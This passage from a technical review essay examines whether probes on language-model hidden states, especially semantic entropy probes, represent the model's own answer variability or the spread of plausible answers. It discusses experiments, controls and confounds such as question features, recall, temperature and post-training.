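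These were toy processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the model's hidden states, so a model could keep only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the attention mechanism modifies the ideal update. The theory also gives no prediction about sequences unlike those in training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out, and semantic entropy probes face such sequences whenever somebody asks a new question.

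### Belief states in large language models

Large models learn mostly from ordinary text, but they can also learn a new process from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, 20,000-token strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The researchers designed 30 of these themselves, so those are unlikely to have been in the training data. The models' predictions settled after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Linear probes on the later tokens recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random belief states did very badly.

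They also tested whether next-token probabilities alone could account for this. For two of the four families of processes, the hidden states predicted the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities did. Results were mixed for the third family. In the fourth, belief states and next-token probabilities are mathematically equivalent, so no linear probe could separate them. Changing the hidden states to encode a different belief state moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief state did not. It is still unclear whether the part of the belief state that goes beyond the next token influences later predictions.

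Balcells and colleagues found that, for most combinations of model and process, a trained readout from the hidden states predicted the next token better than the model's own output did. So the hidden states contain information about the process that the model's output distribution only partly reflects, as one would expect if they represent the source of the text rather than the model's own answers. The evidence is not decisive, because they trained the readout on the true probabilities, and this training could have corrected systematic errors in the model's output.

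In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. Its hidden states varied smoothly with the mean and the standard deviation, along curved surfaces rather than straight lines. The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant, so these hidden states also encode entropy. But the numbers and the model's own predictions have the same spread here, so the hidden states could represent either one.

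The spread of the source and the spread of the model's predictions differ briefly when the source changes. Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers and left the standard deviation at 100. The model's average prediction moved quickly to the new value, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The hidden states followed the same path, so they did not simply reflect how random the source was. They reflected either the uncertainty justified by the evidence or the uncertainty in the model's predictions. The result fits both readings, because a sensible observer would also have been less sure for a while after the switch.

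Evidence from ordinary prose is thinner. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write text while he nudged its hidden states in one of eight directions, switching between them by a fixed rule. He then trained a small transformer on the text. A linear probe predicted an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49, and it picked the right direction 57.7% of the time, against 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model trained on text in which the directions changed by a different rule still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from knowing which was likely to come next. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for belief-like structure in Gemma-2-9B without any planted variable. It found 13 candidates,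 but only a few passed tests of whether they predicted anything, and it calls the evidence preliminary.

### Several right answers, or one that the evidence does not settle

A model might divide its probability equally among four answers to each of two questions. The first is "Name a prime below 10", to which 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all correct. The second is about the first name of a small town's mayor in 1911, and the model's four answers are Hans, Karl, Otto and Emil. In both cases the entropy is −4 × ¼ ln ¼ = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. In this example, people pick the four primes equally often, and every text about the town gives the mayor the same name.

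| | Prime below 10 | Mayor's first name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4 | 1 |
| Model's semantic entropy | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Entropy of the text distribution | 1.39 | 0 |
| Divergence of the model from the text | 0 | 1.39 |
| Expected loss | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The model's loss is equally high on both questions. The loss on the primes question is unavoidable, but a model that had retained the mayor's name would have almost no loss on the mayor question. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict the same label for both, so its training doesn't teach it to tell them apart.

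For the primes, four answers are reasonable whoever is answering. For the mayor, four answers are reasonable given only the model's memory, but the town's records would narrow them to one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the general point that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on context, since two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate when a second is added.

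The world-directed reading could therefore mean that hidden states represent how many answers are correct, or how many are reasonable given the model's evidence. If they represent the number of correct answers, the hidden states should differ between the prime question and the mayor question even though the model's entropy is the same for both. If they represent the number of reasonable answers, the hidden states may be similar for both questions, which would make this reading very hard to separate from the self-directed one.

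### Predicting when a larger model will be confident

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on individual tokens. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, while "Vänern is" can continue in many ways. Nobody has the true probabilities for ordinary text, so they used a larger model to approximate them. They count a small model's uncertainty about the next token as epistemic if the larger model is confident, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model is also uncertain.

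They used pairs of models from the same family, such as LLaMA 7B with LLaMA 30B or 65B, and Pythia 1.4B with Pythia 12B. The text was mostly Wikipedia articles created after LLaMA's training data ended, because the larger model would otherwise be confident about passages it had memorised. They trained probes on the smaller model's hidden states to predict whether the larger model's entropy would be high or near zero.

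The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well by reading the small model's uncertainty. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, usually 2 to 3 bits. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits (1.39 nats), so the prime and mayor examples lie at the bottom of the band. In the main experiment, one class contained tokens on which the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and the other contained tokens on which it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They balanced the classes both overall and for each preceding token, so that a probe could not succeed by learning that many different tokens can follow a full stop.

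They included several baselines. One predicts the class from the small model's exact entropy, using the best possible threshold. Another does the same after fine-tuning the small model's output layer to imitate the larger model. The table gives the AUROC for these and for linear probes trained on Wikipedia.

| Method and test text | LLaMA 7B / 30B | LLaMA 7B / 65B | Pythia 1.4B / 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
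| Entropy threshold, Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Entropy threshold after fine-tuning, Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe, Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe, Stack Exchange (question-and-answer forums) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Linear probe, European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Ahdritz and colleagues summarise the results as an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia and above 0.8 on code. The LLaMA probes reach the Wikipedia figure and the 7B/30B probe reaches the code figure, but the Pythia probes reach neither. Another baseline, which used only the current token's embedding, scored 0.54 for LLaMA 7B and 65B.

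The main experiment left out tokens on which the larger model's entropy was intermediate, which a practical system could not do. When these tokens were kept and the classes were split at 1 bit, the linear probe for LLaMA 7B and 65B reached 0.83, compared with 0.58 for the entropy threshold.

This is the best evidence that the probes read the spread of plausible answers in the world. The small model's next-token entropy is nearly the same for both classes, so the probe must be using something else in the hidden states that correlates with whether the text has one continuation or many. A small model can apparently represent that a question has a definite answer even when it doesn't have the answer.

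The probe might still be using something simpler than the spread of plausible answers. Ahdritz and colleagues noticed that the tokens on which only the small model was uncertain tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms. A probe that recognised that a date was coming next would do well without representing how many dates were possible. Probes on the first layer of Pythia 1.4B, which has done very little processing, picked up much of the signal, though a middle layer did better. The probes' transfer to code suggests that they don't rely purely on patterns specific to Wikipedia, but they could still be recognising names and numbers, which code also contains.

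### The in-context test

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried to detect the difference without training a probe. They expected a model to adopt an answer in the prompt when it is missing a fact, and to ignore that answer when it faces an open choice.

They first checked that a transformer could behave this way. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions made of bits. The first bit marks the type of question, the next bits identify the question, and the answer is a single bit. For questions marked 0, the answer is chosen at random once and then stays fixed, so the model could memorise it. For questions marked 1, the answer is random every time. In their examples, the trained model gave the two possible answers about equal probability for both types. They then put a copy of the question with an answer before the prompt. The model adopted that answer for the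 fixed type, whether or not it was correct, and kept its even split for the random type.

A model can therefore learn to treat the two sources of spread differently even when its output probabilities are the same. But the artificial questions include a bit that identifies the type, which ordinary questions lack.

For real text, they took the small model's most likely next tokens. For each one, they appended the token to the prompt, put the result in front of a second copy of the prompt, and measured the entropy of the model's next prediction. The score was the lowest of these entropies, so a low score means that at least one suggested token made the model much more certain. With LLaMA 7B as the small model and 30B as the large one, the score had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.56 for the small model's own entropy. With LLaMA 30B and 65B, the AUROC was only 0.61, and on Pythia the method performed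 at or barely above chance.

The results also depended on a marker that separates documents. In a separate comparison, the AUROC was 0.68 with the marker between the two copies and 0.56 without any marker. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the marker makes the added text look like an independent document that happens to contain the missing fact. This explanation is reasonable, but a method this sensitive to formatting is weak evidence about what models represent in general.

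### A larger model is only a stand-in for the world

The labels in these experiments come from a larger model's output distribution, not from the world. When neither model has retained a fact, the token goes into the high-entropy class along with the truly open choices, so that class includes both the mayor question and the prime question. The opposite error occurs when the larger model has memorised a passage and assigns high probability to one wording where others were plausible. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

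They expected a better large model to reduce the mixing, but LLaMA 65B gave about the same results as 30B. The 30B model may already have been good enough, or the improvement may have been cancelled out because a stronger model also finds patterns in text that a small one cannot anticipate. Probes trained on labels from the 30B model lost only a few points when tested on labels from the 65B model, so they were not tuned to one particular large model. But the models in each family share an architecture and training data, so the probes could be predicting what a better-trained model in the same family would output, which may not be the number of reasonable answers.

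The labels also measure uncertainty over tokens instead of meanings. If a sentence could equally well continue with "big" or "large", both models are uncertain about the next token even though the meaning is settled. Semantic entropy is designed to ignore such differences. So Ahdritz and colleagues may have found a representation of uncertainty about wording rather than about answers.

They tried to avoid the stand-in by using questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A forward question, such as which country Stockholm is in, has one answer, while the reverse question, which asks for a place in Sweden, has at least five. These questions are very close to the mayor and prime examples. They report that they got no results because they could not write a varied enough set of questions and the models did not respond to them as expected.

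### Later attempts to separate ambiguity from ignorance

*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions to keep factual uncertainty, about whether an answer is true, apart from semantic uncertainty, about which of several meanings or continuations is intended. Removing the ambiguity from the questions makes factual uncertainty easier to measure, but it can't show whether hidden states separate the two kinds.

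Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from the same split of the expected loss into entropy and divergence. They call the entropy of the true distribution aleatoric uncertainty and the model's divergence from it epistemic uncertainty. On this definition the prime question has no epistemic uncertainty and the mayor question has nothing else. The true distribution is unknown, so they replace it with an ideal version of the same model, with identical weights and a perfect prompt. Let h be the actual model's last hidden state, h\* the ideal model's, and W the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. Then

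KL(P_ideal ‖ P_actual) ≤ 2 ‖W‖ ‖h\* − h‖

The bound holds because each token's score differs between the two versions by at most ‖W‖ ‖h\* − h‖, and the softmax at most doubles that difference in the log-probabilities. Bakman and colleagues then describe the gap between h\* and h as a sum of gaps along interpretable directions. One such gap arises if the ideal model draws heavily on the supplied text and the actual model does not.

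They can't compute h\*, so for tasks in which the model answers from a supplied passage, they choose three directions by hypothesis, representing reliance on the passage, understanding of it, and honesty. They extract each direction from a small number of labelled examples and combine the three activations into a score that requires no sampling. They report gains of up to 13 points over other supervised methods on the prediction-rejection ratio, which, like AUROC, measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones.

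This is good evidence that the score is useful, but weaker evidence that it isolates epistemic uncertainty. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the output may barely change even when the gap between hidden states is large. The three directions might also just be good predictors of error. The critical test would be whether the score stays low on a question with several correct answers and high on one the model cannot answer, which success at detecting wrong answers does not establish.

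*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes a maths question for which a model's sampled answers gave the same wrong result. The model's semantic uncertainty was therefore low, yet its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. If such cases are common, that direction could represent how unsettled the question is given the model's evidence, or how likely the model is to be wrong, but it does not represent the model's variability.

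The most direct comparison of ambiguity with ignorance comes from *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which describes probes trained on deliberately created uncertainty. The researchers imitated ignorance by damaging the model's performance, for example by making it unlearn material. They imitated ambiguity by training on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators have marked the ambiguous questions. The ignorance-based probes beat a baseline probe in 11 of 12 settings, and the ambiguity-based probes did so in 8.

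If hidden states represented ambiguity and ignorance in the same way, the two kinds of training should have worked about equally well. The difference suggests that the representations are partly distinct, though the 8 successes suggest some overlap. But the probes were also trained on different material, and ambiguous questions may be recognisable from their wording. Comparing the probes on questions matched for semantic entropy, as Ahdritz and colleagues did for single tokens, would rule out the model's own variability as an explanation.

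## The case that the signal comes from the question or from the probe

A semantic entropy probe could succeed even if hidden states represent neither the model's variability nor the spread of plausible answers. Hidden states encode many features of a question, such as whether it asks for a date, its subject and how familiar its names are. The probe could learn which of these features correlate with varied answers.

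Suppose a hidden state contains three such features: y is 1 for a yes/no question, d is 1 if the question asks for a date, and f is the familiarity of the name in it, from 0 to 1. A trained probe might compute

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5 − 2y + d − 3f)))

The probe gives a score of 0.90 to a question about an obscure mayor's date of birth (f = 0.1), 0.38 to one about Napoleon's, and 0.03 to a yes/no question about Napoleon. This ranking would probably match semantic entropy quite well, but only the probe computes the sum. The model computed the three features for other purposes, and the weights that combine them into a forecast come from the training labels. BioASQ's yes/no questions are probably a simple real example of this.

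### Predicting from the text of the question

One way to test this reading is to train a second predictor on the same labels without giving it the model's hidden states. It can use word counts, sentence embeddings from a separate encoder, or another language model's hidden states instead. None of the baselines that Kossen and colleagues list uses only the question's text.

If a predictor that sees only the question's text does as well as the probe, the information is in the text and easy to extract, but the model may still represent it. Word counts can show that a question is in French, for example, but that doesn't mean a language model has no representation of its prompt's language. The result is also ambiguous if the probe does clearly better, because a large model's states may simply encode the obscurity of a town mentioned in the question better than a small encoder does. The comparison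 is most informative when the text-only predictor is about as capable as the model under study.

Most published comparisons have targets other than semantic entropy. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) comes fairly close, since one of its targets is a model's expected success rate. Linear probes on states from before the answer beat prompt length and TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to rare words. But the probes recovered difficulty for human test-takers more easily than the model's own success rate, which suggests the states describe the question at least as well as they describe the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict the set of capabilities a request calls for. On requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the label right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-based predictors.

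Probes did poorly in other comparisons. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that four features related to difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt's length, predicted correctness on new data better than every probe on hidden states from before the answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), once both predictors had information about the question's difficulty, using hidden states from the first 48 tokens of an answer improved AUROC by only 0.014 over a TF-IDF predictor that used the same tokens (95% interval −0.023 to 0.050).

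*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compares how well a model's accuracy on different kinds of visual question can be predicted from its own hidden states and from those of other models. Only one model's hidden states carried a signal on the image conditions. For that model, the partial correlation was 0.44 with its own states, and 0.35 and 0.33 with those of two other models. The small advantage of its own states could easily be chance.

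Labels can also reflect features of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* describes probes that seemed to predict correctness when the labels came from keyword matching, which partly measures the surface of an answer. Stricter judging changed which predictors worked. Semantic entropy labels have a similar weakness, because the grouping step can put a year and a full date in different groups, as in the BSkyB example. This raises the measured entropy of date questions, so a probe that recognises them would score higher by predicting the entailment classifier's mistake.

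### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks*, proposed a check on how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers train a second probe of the same design on randomly assigned labels, such as one fixed label for each word. The model's hidden states should not encode this arbitrary rule, so any success comes from the probe memorising it. The real probe's selectivity is its score minus the control probe's score.

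*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the position's success rate but randomizes which states are labeled as successes. A probe can do well on the shuffled labels only by learning the success rate of each position.

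For semantic entropy, the type of question could take the place of position. Suppose a test set has 100 "who" questions, of which 60 have high entropy, and 100 yes/no questions, of which 10 do. A probe that recognised only the type would have an AUROC of

(60/70)(90/130) + ½ [(60/70)(40/130) + (10/70)(90/130)] ≈ 0.77

The control probe's score of 0.77 is within the range that Kossen and colleagues report for their probes, although the control probe can't tell one "who" question from another. A real probe that scored 0.85 on the same questions would have a selectivity (its score minus the control's) of only 0.08. Even a high selectivity would rule out only the type of question as the explanation, because the real probe might still be using the familiarity of names.

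Shuffling labels across the whole training set is a much weaker control because it breaks the link between the labels and every feature of the input. A probe that relied on a feature that merely correlates with the label would therefore also fall to chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect wrong medical answers. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.488. They take this as confirmation that the signal comes from correctness, but it suggests only that no information leaked from the training set to the test set.

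### Removing information from the hidden states

A different kind of control removes information and measures what changes. If u is a direction of length 1 from which a probe reads a property, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

is the hidden state without its component along u. Researchers can remove a suspected correlate and then retrain the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this to prompt length. Removing length from every dimension of the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.842, and length alone scored 0.657. Prompt length therefore explains little of that probe's success. The method deals only with correlates that researchers think of, and removes only the part that a linear formula can capture.

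In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) remove the decoded property and let the model continue from the altered state. If the model's behaviour changes no more than when random directions are removed, the model probably wasn't using the linear form of the property at that layer. It could still be using a nonlinear form, or a copy of the information at another token. A change in behaviour is hard to interpret if the direction mixes several properties. For example, removing a "high entropy" direction that mostly encodes obscure names would change how the model handles those names, which might change its answers even if no representation of variability was involved.

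### Reconstructing the target from something else

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) documents several ways in which a probe can appear to find information that it actually reconstructs from something else. The study tests whether a model's hidden state, just before it picks one of two actions, contains information about the path it will reject. Each prompt describes a small graph in which actions A and B lead along separate chains of states to rewards, and Gemma-4-31B answers with one letter. The study covers rejected paths in a puzzle with one best answer, not sampling variability, but a rejected path is somewhat like an answer the model could have given and did not, and the problem of interpretation is the same.

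Sion first planned to decode the last state on the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot puzzles, that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program that looked for the smallest number could have found it. Sion switched to the second state on the rejected branch, which the probe had to pick from six candidates. The puzzles came in pairs with different rejected branches but the same best action, and the probe succeeded only if it was right on both. Guessing independently on each puzzle would succeed on about 2.8% of pairs.

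Sion fixed the probe, the baselines and the criterion in advance and used the test data only once. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, with no access to hidden states, scored 0.195.

Sion concludes that the probe failed the test, not that Gemma lacks a representation of the rejected path. Later diagnostics showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt, because it represented the candidates by their out-of-context embeddings. A new probe that used the candidates' hidden states from the prompt reached 0.688. But each puzzle had only two states at the relevant depth, so the other state could be inferred from the chosen one, and a control that used this elimination reached 0.818.

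The repaired test used pairs of puzzles in which two possible continuations of the rejected branch swapped roles. The model's choice, the candidates and the candidates' hidden states were identical within each pair, so a decoder that used only these would give the same answer to both puzzles, and its accuracy could not exceed 0.5. To check that the probe was sensitive enough, Sion also tested it on the chosen branch, where it identified the first state among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886 and the continuation with 0.756. For the rejected continuation, its accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18), not significantly different from chance. It reached 0.703 in a different condition, where the candidates' hidden states could differ between the paired puzzles.

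Sion describes the repaired test as exploratory and does not conclude from it that the model has no representation of rejected paths. The 0.703 does not show that the model simulates those paths either, since it could come from generic processing of the changed rules or from working backward from the rewards. Sion did not run a sealed follow-up because, with about 600 groups of puzzles, it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one observed.

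Researchers could test semantic entropy probes the same way, by pairing questions that match in type, topic and the familiarity of their names, but where one has high semantic entropy and the other low. A probe that used only the matched features would do no better than chance at picking the higher-entropy question in each pair.

### Changing the wording, the subject or the dataset

If a probe has learned features of its training questions, its performance should fall when those features change. Most recent tests of this use correctness labels, so they provide better evidence about accuracy probes than about semantic entropy probes.

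Mishra and colleagues took 500 US medical licensing questions and had a model rewrite each in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. They trained probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
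| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset: Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

The AUROC fell by 0.21 from only 0.775, which left the probes not far above chance. Rewriting the Indian questions in the American format did not help (0.559, against 0.561 without rewriting). Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the most plausible cause is the way each exam constructs its wrong options. The probes had apparently learned something about the exam as well as about medicine. This cause would not directly apply to semantic entropy probes, whose labels come from a model's own free answers. Still, the result shows that a probe can be robust to large changes in wording and still depend on its dataset.

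*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested probes on programs written by two models. Probes that predicted whether a model had judged its own program correctly did not transfer between two programming benchmarks, and for gpt-oss-20b the AUROC fell from 0.829 to 0.478. Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. When the programming language changed, all methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when ranking different programs for the same problem.

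*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows how well question difficulty alone can predict whether an answer is correct. Its predictor uses only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, not the text of the question or the reasoning. For 92% of the problems, there was just one other attempt. On 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range that papers on hidden-state probes report.

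Researchers can check a correctness probe on several answers to the same question. Semantic entropy has only one value for a given model, prompt and sampling setting, so a semantic entropy probe's only task is to rank questions. Researchers can test such a probe with the question held constant only by changing the text around the question or by changing the model. Testing on another question set does not hold the question constant. For example, *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) describes a test in which semantic entropy probes are trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. Both sets consist mainly of factual questions, so a probe could use question type and obscure names as cues in both.

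### Familiar names and recalled facts

Whether the model has recalled something about the subject is the most promising candidate for a feature that carries over between question sets. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect this recall, not whether the answer is true. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual prompts built from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and divided the wrong answers into two groups.

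To sort the model's errors, they blocked its attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output distribution changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. An example is giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, because the two names often occur near each other in text. Otherwise they classed the error as unassociated, as when a model guesses a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. For Llama, this gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

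On Llama, existing detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69. When trained to refuse, the model learned to decline 82% of the unassociated cases but only 33% of the associated ones. The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors partly guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in how attention works. They point out, however, that altering the hidden states of the name and of the last token had similar effects in both groups.

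The popularity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, explains much of the pattern. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors, and 52% were correct. A probe could therefore identify many of the errors by detecting little more than the subject's popularity.

Cheang and colleagues studied greedy answers, so they didn't test the connection with variability, but it is a natural inference. A model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago will probably repeat the error on most runs, while its guesses about an unknown person will probably vary. If so, a probe that detects recall would predict semantic entropy better than it predicts correctness and would also work on new subjects, which fits the results of Kossen and colleagues.

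However, a model can be familiar with a name without being able to recall facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which studies a family of Polish models, reports that models recognise a name long before they have reliable facts about it. The paper also describes earlier work that found directions in hidden states for known and unknown names, and showed that these directions influence how the model looks up facts about them. If a question asked for a fact the model lacked about a familiar name, a probe that relied on familiarity would predict consistent answers, but the model's samples would probably vary.

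A hidden state that marks a name as known depends partly on the model, because the same name can be familiar to one model and not to another. But it doesn't measure how much the model's answers vary. If a question names a famous actor and asks for any one of his films, the model can recognize the actor and still name different films across samples.

### How far the context experiment and transfer answer the objection

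The context experiment is the strongest reply, because the probe's scores fell even though the question stayed the same. Features of the question therefore probably don't fully explain the signal, at least for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA.

The experiment does not rule out that the probe detects recall. When the prompt includes a passage, the model can find the answer there instead of in its memory, and the hidden states in the two cases may have something in common. A probe that detects whether the model has found an answer would then respond to the passage as this one did. The hidden state it detects would make the answers vary less without representing their variability.

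The transfer results are weaker evidence. Semantic entropy probes beat accuracy probes on unfamiliar question sets, which suggests that they depend less on the peculiarities of one set. But all four sets contain short factual questions, and a yes/no format or an obscure name means much the same in each. The comparison also tested how well the probes predicted wrong answers rather than semantic entropy. A text-only predictor trained on the same semantic entropy labels might transfer just as well.

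A comparison of this kind has already weakened one result on variability, because a text-only version of Levy and colleagues' forecaster did as well as a head on OLMo's own states. For semantic entropy probes, the most useful comparison would use the same labels to train probes on the model's own states, probes on the states of an equally capable model, and a text-only predictor, then test all three on new questions matched by type and by how familiar their names are. If the probes on the model's own states did clearly better, features of the question would not be enough to explain the result, but a state that reflects successful recall still could be.

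## Cases where a model's variability and the spread of plausible answers differ

On most factual questions, a model's variability and the number of reasonable answers are either both high or both low, so a probe trained on such questions could be detecting either one. Suppose a test set has 100 questions with high semantic entropy and 100 with low, and the spread of plausible answers matches the entropy label for 85 questions in each group. A probe that detected only whether several answers were plausible would have an AUROC of 0.85. Kossen and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95 for short answers, and such a probe could get any score in that range if the match were between 70% and 95%.

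Only questions where the model's variability differs from the spread of plausible answers can distinguish the two readings. A model's answers can vary when only one answer is right, as with the mayor's first name. This is a weak test, because a defender of the world-directed reading can say that the hidden state represents which answers are reasonable given only the model's memory. A stronger test is a question that the model answers the same way every time, although several answers are plausible and the model knows more than one of them.

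### Temperature

Sampling temperature acts only after the last layer, so a probe at the last token of the prompt gives the same score at a temperature of 0.1 as at 2, however much the model's variability changes.

The sampling temperature can change which of two questions gets the more varied answers. For example, one question might have three candidate answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and another might have two tied answers with all others far behind. The first question's answers have higher entropy at temperature 1, but the second's do at temperature 0.5.

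| Entropy in nats | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Two tied answers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model's answers vary more on the first question at a temperature of 1, and more on the second at 0.5. A probe gives each question a single score, so its ranking of the two will be wrong at one of these temperatures. It can track variability only at the temperature researchers used to sample its training answers, which was 1 for Kossen and colleagues.

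A defender of the self-directed reading can reply that the state represents a disposition. A vase packed in foam is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it on a hard floor without the foam. Similarly, the state could represent how much the answers would vary at a temperature of 1, whatever the current temperature.

This reply needs a reason to choose a temperature of 1 over 0.5. A fairly good one is that pretraining computes its loss from the probabilities at a temperature of 1, so the model's scores fit its training text at that setting. But for the same reason, the model's variability should be closest to the spread of answers in that text at a temperature of 1. The reply therefore defends the self-directed reading at the setting where it is hardest to distinguish from the world-directed one.

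A model's text may contain traces of the sampling temperature, since odd word choices are more likely at high temperatures. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a Gemini model that correctly judged its temperature after writing a short sentence and reflecting on it. They count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only that the internal state help cause an accurate report of it.

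In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked the models for a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and neither did better than guessing.

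Song, Lederman and colleagues compare this to a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly reports a fever. The patient has learned something true about their own body, but anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. A probe at the end of an answer could likewise pick up the sampling temperature from the words, without the hidden state representing it as the model's own setting.

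### Post-training and instructions to choose at random

Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, can make the model favour one answer where several are equally good. Suppose a pretrained model asked to name a fruit says "apple" 40% of the time, "banana" 30%, "mango" 20% and "orange" 10%, for an entropy of 1.28 nats. If post-training raises "apple" to 95% and leaves 5% for "banana", the entropy falls to 0.20 nats, even though there are just as many fruits to name. After post-training, a probe's score for this prompt should fall on the self-directed reading and stay high on the world-directed reading.

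Post-training also changes the hidden states, so a probe fitted to the pretrained model might fail on the post-trained one for unrelated reasons. Researchers would have to fit a new probe to the post-trained model, using ordinary factual questions, and then apply it to prompts like the fruit one. This would test whether the probe follows the model's variability or the spread of plausible answers when its training questions don't distinguish the two. Showing that some probe can recover the old spread would not be enough, because post-training starts from the pretrained weights and the middle layers may well keep traces of the answers the model would have given before.

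Instructions to choose at random provide a similar test without further training. If a prompt asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10, all ten answers are equally acceptable, and a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A model that answered 7 in 70% of runs and divided the rest equally among the other numbers would have an entropy of 1.27 nats, and one that always answered 7 would have an entropy of zero. A probe that tracks the spread of plausible answers should give this prompt a high score for all three models, while one that tracks the model's own variability should give a different score for each.

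Such instructions are informative when the model's habits override them, and less useful when it obeys them. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France but tells the model to ignore the facts and reply "Paris" or "Rome" at random. If the model obeys, its answers will vary, and a high probe score could reflect either the model's own variability or the spread of acceptable answers, because the instruction has made both replies acceptable.

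### Questions with several right answers

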